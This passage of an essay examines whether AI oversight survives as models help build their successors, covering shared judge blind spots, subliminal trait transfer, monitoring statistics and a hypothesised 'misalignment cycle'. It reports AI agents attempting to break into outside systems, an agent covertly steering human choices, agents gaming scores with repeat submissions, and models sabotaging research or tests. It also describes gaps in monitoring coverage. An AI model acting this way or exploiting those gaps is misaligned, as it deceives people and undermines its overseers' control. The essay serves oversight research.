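She could test both on questions whose answers somebody else knows. This would reveal the copier, but it wouldn't show how the better student behaves on questions nobody can answer yet, which are the reason for building a superhuman system.

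### Judges that miss the same mistake

An overseer who can't judge the work herself may ask several AI systems to check it. If each misses 10% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, only one error in a thousand will get past three of them. But if half of the errors each one misses are errors that none of the systems can detect, about 5% will get past all three, and about as many would get past three hundred. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* gave an early warning of this problem in 2025.

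In 2026, a mathematician called Nie used AI to find a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, which had been open for more than 55 years. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), twelve separate rounds of checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found nothing wrong with an early draft. A checking tool called OSVerify then found an error that affected three places in the argument, and suggested fixes.

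If each round had an independent 20% chance of detecting the error, all twelve would have missed it only about 7% of the time. So the error was probably either very hard for those models to detect or in a blind spot they shared, even though they came from two rival companies.

OSVerify ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than GPT-6 Astra, so a weaker model can catch what stronger ones have missed, at least when it works differently. The tool also found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that had passed the company's internal review. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions still held. These individual successes don't show how often the tool misses errors or raises false alarms.

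False alarms matter because somebody has to deal with them. When the writer in Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the October release, its answer described at least one of the best-known results as "a serious hallucination". That verdict may be correct or a false alarm, and a reader who couldn't assess the proof would be no better able to assess the verdict.

Overseers can at least plant errors to measure how often their judges fail. If they hide 100 mistakes in a large body of work and the AI judges find 80, the judges probably miss about a fifth of mistakes like those. Using judges from several companies, alongside people and tools such as Lean, should bring that share down. But people can only plant mistakes they can think of, and a much stronger system may make mistakes, or hide them, in ways nobody has thought of, which the judges could miss even if they found all 100 planted ones.

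## Whether oversight survives from one generation to the next

A fault that the judges miss in one generation of AI may spread to the next, because the faulty model may help write its successor's code, choose the training data and run the tests. Even a small risk of this adds up over many generations, as the earlier calculation showed.

Imagine that each succession preserves the intended dispositions, such as willingness to accept correction, with probability 0.95. The chance that they survive ten successions is

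0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

An audit that catches 80% of faulty models and never rejects a sound one would improve these odds. If a model fails the audit, the developers train another, and they repeat this until one passes. Out of 100 attempts, the audit passes the 95 sound models and one of the five faulty ones. A model that passes is therefore sound with probability 95/96, and the chance that oversight survives ten successions rises to about 0.90.

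These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. The table extends them to longer chains and adds two cases in which the risk shrinks as developers learn. Here n is a succession's position in the chain.

| Risk at each succession | Chance after 10 | After 100 | After 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 5%, with the audit | 90% | 35% | almost 0 |
| 5% ÷ n | 86% | 77% | 49% |
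| 5% ÷ n² | 92% | 92% | 92% |

If failures are independent and nobody can recover from one, the chance of keeping control for ever is above zero only when the failure rates have a finite sum:

ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ + … < ∞

where εₙ is the risk at the nth succession. Dividing 5% by n isn't enough, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Dividing it by n² is enough, and the chance never falls below about 92%.

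But control could still last a very long time without lasting for ever. If the risk of losing it in the nth generation were 5% ÷ n, people would have an even chance of keeping control through hundreds of thousands of generations, and few would worry that the chance eventually goes to zero. Yampolskiy's comparison with perpetual motion fits a constant risk much better than one that keeps falling.

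### Repairs and repeats

The result also changes if people can recover from a failure. Suppose they lose control in 5% of successions, but have a 50% chance of regaining it in each generation after that. In the long run they are in control for

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 91%

of generations, however many there are. That isn't permanent control, but people put up with power cuts on similar terms. It depends on every lapse being repairable. If one lapse in ten is final, the risk of losing control permanently is 0.5% per succession, and the chance of avoiding that through a hundred successions is about 61%.

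Failures may also be correlated, because a company builds successive models with the same staff, methods and often data. In the extreme case, there is a 95% chance that the company's method works in every generation and a 5% chance that it works in none. The chance of keeping control is then 95% whether there are ten successions or a million.

Correlation therefore helps permanence but weakens audits. If the training method causes a fault, training another model the same way will reproduce it. Blind spots shared by the audits are worse. If each generation's audit had an independent 80% chance of finding an inherited fault, fewer than one fault in a hundred would get past three audits. If all the audits miss the same kinds of fault, 20% will get past them, whether there are three audits or thirty. A long clean record could then mean either that the method works or that the audits miss its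 failures.

### Trusting a successor one cannot predict

An AI that designs its own successor has a similar problem of trust. If it could work out every decision a cleverer successor would make, it wouldn't need the successor. So it has to trust the successor on general grounds, for example because the successor takes only actions it has proved safe. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares discussed this in a 2015 paper, *Vingean Reflection*, named after Vernor Vinge, who doubted that people could foresee what a much cleverer mind would do.

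In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had pointed out an obstacle, which comes from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Suppose that the AI and its successor reason from the same axioms, T, and write □S for "T proves S". To rely on the successor's proof of S, the AI has to know that □S implies S, in other words that S is true if T proves it. Löb's theorem says:

if T proves (□S → S), then T proves S

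To rely on any proof its successor might find, the AI must prove □S → S for every statement S, including "0 = 1". But then, by Löb's theorem, T proves that 0 = 1. Axioms that prove a contradiction prove everything, including that every action is safe. A consistent AI therefore can't prove that its successor's proofs are always right, even if the successor is an exact copy.

A partial answer is to give the first AI an extra axiom, that whatever T proves is true. It can then trust a successor that uses only T. But that successor lacks the extra axiom, so it can trust only a successor with even weaker axioms. An AI that starts with a hundred layers of such axioms could trust a chain of a hundred generations, each able to prove less than the one before.

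In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues found an approach that uses probabilities instead of proofs. Their "logical inductor" assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, revises them as it computes, and learns to treat its own later estimates as reliable. The method avoids the obstacle because it never requires certainty. But its guarantees hold only in the long run, and it needs far too much computation to be practical.

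The Löbian obstacle is less of a threat to present methods than it may sound, because language models don't wait for a proof before they act, and companies judge a successor mostly by testing it. But the obstacle does count against letting a trusted AI certify its own successors by proof, since developers would still need a reason from outside the system to believe its axioms.

### An inherited liking for owls

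Trained models can also pass on traits without anyone intending it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told a language model that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers, and trained another copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time after it.

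The researchers call this subliminal learning. It also happened with a teacher they had trained to write insecure code, which had made it behave badly in other ways too. A student trained on that teacher's numbers gave some harmful answers to ordinary questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues have a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose both models start with the same parameters, and a little extra training changes the teacher's parameters by Δ. This changes its outputs by roughly JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output depends on each parameter. If the student takes one small training step towards those outputs, its parameters change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step and Jᵀ is J with its rows and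 columns swapped. Multiplying the two changes entry by entry and adding up gives

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

The student model never moves away from the teacher, and it usually moves some way towards it. This is true whatever the outputs are about, which is why training a student on numbers the teacher generated can also change which animals it favours in its answers. If the two models start with different parameters, the result no longer follows.

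A company should therefore largely avoid subliminal learning between generations if it trains each one from new random parameters, but perhaps not if it makes a new model by updating an old one. Later work by Simon Schrodi and colleagues suggests that the effect is fragile. It depended mostly on a few tokens where teacher models with different preferences would have produced different tokens, and rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

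Models can still pass on traits in the ordinary way, through the content of their text. If an old model writes thousands of examples in which an assistant flatters its user, a new model trained on them will probably learn to flatter, whatever parameters it started with. People can at least look for flattery in the text, whereas they would find nothing wrong with the numbers from the model that loved owls.

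### How much of AI research AI already does

An old model has more opportunities to affect a new one if it does more of the work of building it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divides that work into carrying out tasks, reviewing them, and deciding what to do.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. By November the figure was above 90%, according to Pistillo and colleagues. These figures measure how much code Claude writes rather than how valuable it is. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

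People still make more of the decisions than Claude does. Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. People still set the overall direction and decide whether to release a model.

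Human approval may be less reliable than it seems. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. To judge how much the agents influenced them, we would also need to know how often people would have chosen those options anyway.

Human review is already rare. In August, about 30,000 agents worked at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000, Mint reports. A second system examined the agents' transcripts afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week. Further automated review reduced these to about 50, which people read.

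Pistillo and colleagues use the rate of flags to estimate that Anthropic's agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People read 50 of them, or about one in every million or two. These are supposed to be the most serious, so they should reveal more than a random sample would. (If people read 50 random transcripts and found nothing wrong, they could be confident only that fewer than about 6% had a fault.) But if the automated review ranks a serious case too low, nobody reads it.

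Anthropic tested its automated code reviewer on past changes and found it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. Those were ordinary bugs that skilled engineers had missed, so the result may be a poor guide to how often an audit would detect that a model had stopped accepting correction. If the audit in the opening example caught only a third of failures, the chance of oversight surviving ten successions would be about 71% instead of 90%.

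### Who checks the figures?

Nearly all these figures come from the companies themselves, which decide what to count and when to publish it. Outsiders have sometimes been unconvinced. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its case. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

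Between August and October, METR made its own assessment inside Anthropic. According to Globaia, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as three. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, which mostly helped researchers rather than working alone.

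This is better evidence than a company's own survey, but METR could not publish all of it. Pistillo and colleagues point out that most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and that a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through the assessment. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own staff (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*), which may make future figures easier to verify.

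Companies have a strong reason to delegate more to AI in the meantime. Anthropic reports that Claude spends about 80% of the time in its working sessions waiting for a person. Without the waiting, the same work could take a fifth of the time. A company that kept people involved would have to accept that delay, while its rivals might not.

### The misalignment cycle

Pistillo and colleagues worry that delegation could start what they call a misalignment cycle:

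1. A company unknowingly gives part of its research to a misaligned AI agent.
2. The agent influences the training of the next model, so that the new model is misaligned too.
3. It also interferes with the tests, or helps to run tests that miss the problem.
4. The company gives the new model more work than the old one, because it is more capable, and the cycle repeats.

Anthropic describes a similar danger, in which today's rare cases of misalignment "could compound as the models build their successors". In the earlier sum for faults,

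next F = aF + b

a cycle of this kind would make a greater than 1. If a is 1.2 and b is 1, a model with 10 faults has successors with 13, 17, 21 and 26.

The cycle is a hypothesis, and the report labels its diagram "illustrative". Pistillo and colleagues cite cases in which agents tried to break into government websites and other companies' systems. These cases are evidence that current agents can be misaligned, but much weaker evidence that an agent could make its successor misaligned in the same way, which would require a great deal of influence over training.

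A misaligned agent would also face an alignment problem if it tried to pass its goals on to a successor. If developers can't reliably give a new model the goals they want, an agent working in secret may find it even harder. It could easily produce a successor that was misaligned in a different way and had no interest in helping it. That would still be bad for people, but it wouldn't create a stable conspiracy across generations.

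The cycle doesn't require a plan or an attempt to deceive. A model that tends to flatter people might generate training data full of flattery and then, as a judge, give high marks to a successor that flatters. Subliminal learning shows that a trait can also spread without appearing in the data, at least between models that share a base. This accidental version seems more plausible than the deliberate one, and it would be easier to detect because the model would have no reason to hide it.

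### Automated researchers and ten known faults

AI that helps build its successors could also remove their faults. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten problems, including deception, flattery and invented facts. Teams of five agents, each running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one problem at a time for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, checked the score and tried again. They weren't allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model.

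Each method had to do well on between three and five tests. For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method closed, then took the geometric mean, which for three tests is

(c₁ × c₂ × c₃)^(1/3)

This rewards methods that help on every test. A method that closes 40% of the gap on all three tests scores 40%. One that closes 60% on two tests and nothing on the third scores zero, although its ordinary average is also 40%.

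The agents found methods that reduced all ten problems. The methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In most cases the improvement held up in Petri, an automated audit designed to provoke bad behaviour in conversation. The methods largely preserved the models' ability in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, but the researchers didn't check other abilities. They detected cheating in 2.4% of the agents' attempts, mostly repeat submissions made to get a lucky score, and excluded those attempts.

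For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety research proposed methods for seven of the ten problems. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The agents' result doesn't show that they were better researchers, because the people had to submit an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents could learn from each attempt and try something else. The agents' result was also the best of about 150, which inflates it. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of three percentage points, the best score would be about eight points too high. Chen and colleagues accept both points, and think the result shows that agents can supply many promising ideas for people to refine. The agents cost about $4 an hour,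 compared with $150 for the people.

One part of the study comes closer to a real succession. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had raised that version's alignment score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had trained much more extensively, scored 72%.

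A weaker model did useful work on a stronger one, which is encouraging for the plan to use each generation to check the next. But the gap in ability was small, and the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet was also trying to raise its score on the same kind of audit that the researchers used to compare the two models, so part of what it learned may have been what that audit rewards.

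An earlier experiment gives reason for caution about applying such results to larger systems. In April 2026 Anthropic asked Claude agents to find better ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. In a week, two people had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, but their method didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells.

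### Faults that nobody measures

The ten problems had something in common that made them easier, which is that people already knew how to measure them. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, and three colleagues are more worried about research that nobody can score reliably. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they list three ways in which one generation might fail to align the next:

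- The AI sabotages the research.
- People and AI together can't find a way to align the next system, and they know it.
- They find a method that looks convincing but contains serious errors that nobody has noticed.

Irving and his colleagues focus on the last of these because it could happen even if the AI were honest and people were careful. Deciding whether a set of tests covers everything that matters is a much vaguer task than raising a score on one test. AI and people may make the same mistakes when deciding this, leading to unjustified confidence that the next system is safe.

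Progress on known problems could hide the growth of faults that people can't measure. For example, suppose a model has 10 faults that people can measure and two that they can't. With each new generation, the measurable faults halve while the others grow by 20%.

| Successions | Measurable faults | Other faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
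| 5 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 8.6 | 8.6 |

The test scores improve with every succession, but after the third, the total number of faults, measured and unmeasured, begins to rise. The unmeasured faults might instead shrink along with the measured ones, because fixing a tendency to deceive in one setting often helps in others, as it did on the tests that Chen and colleagues kept hidden. But the hidden tests measured the same ten problems, so they couldn't reveal any others.

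Chen and colleagues also expect some repairs to become slower. Their agents could try a new idea every hour or so because each experiment was short. A fault that appears only after an agent has worked for several days would take much longer to find and fix, so alignment might fall behind even if it kept improving.

### How to test whether safeguards carry over

Researchers could measure inheritance directly by giving a model a harmless quirk, such as a preference for owls, and letting it do the usual share of work on its successor. They could also build a second successor with help from an otherwise identical model without the quirk. If only the first successor preferred owls, the quirk must have come from the model that helped to build it. Continuing for several generations would show whether the quirk faded, persisted or grew, which amounts to estimating a.

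Researchers could test whether a safeguard survives from one generation of AI to the next. For example, they could start with a model that reliably reports its own mistakes and check whether its successors still do so after developers have trained them for other work. This would fill a gap in the study by Chen and colleagues, who didn't test whether their repairs survive long further training on other tasks.

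Showing that the risk is low would take many successions. By the rule used earlier for safety records, 300 successions without a failure would suggest a risk below 1% each time. A company that produced a new generation every four months would need a century to reach 300. Researchers could run hundreds of successions with small models in a laboratory, but like the lake tests in Gillen's shipbuilding analogy, these might not show what would happen under real conditions.

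Developers could plant flaws to test human reviewers as well as AI judges. Pistillo and colleagues propose counting how many of these flaws get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security tests its staff similarly, by adding images of fake weapons to the X-rays they examine. AI companies have begun to test their monitors this way, but none has published a similar test of its human reviewers.

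Such a test should also record how long people take to respond. In one case at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If a large incident produced 5,000 flags and people could review only 50 a week, the review would take almost two years.

One good result would not be enough, because keeping AI as a tool permanently depends on how the risk changes from one generation to the next. If reviewers missed 20% of planted flaws in one generation, 10% in the next and 5% in the one after, they might be keeping up with the systems they check. If they missed 20% each time, even a careful company would be relying on luck in the long run. The planted flaws would have to become subtler as the models improved, or the reviewers would only be getting better at an old test.

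Unknown faults are the hardest to test for, but researchers could at least measure how often they are surprised. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the next generation's failures from what people know about the present one. Developers could publish these predictions before each generation replaces the last, then compare them with what they later found. If they kept finding serious failures that nobody had predicted, they would have good reason to slow down, even if the new model had passed all their tests.
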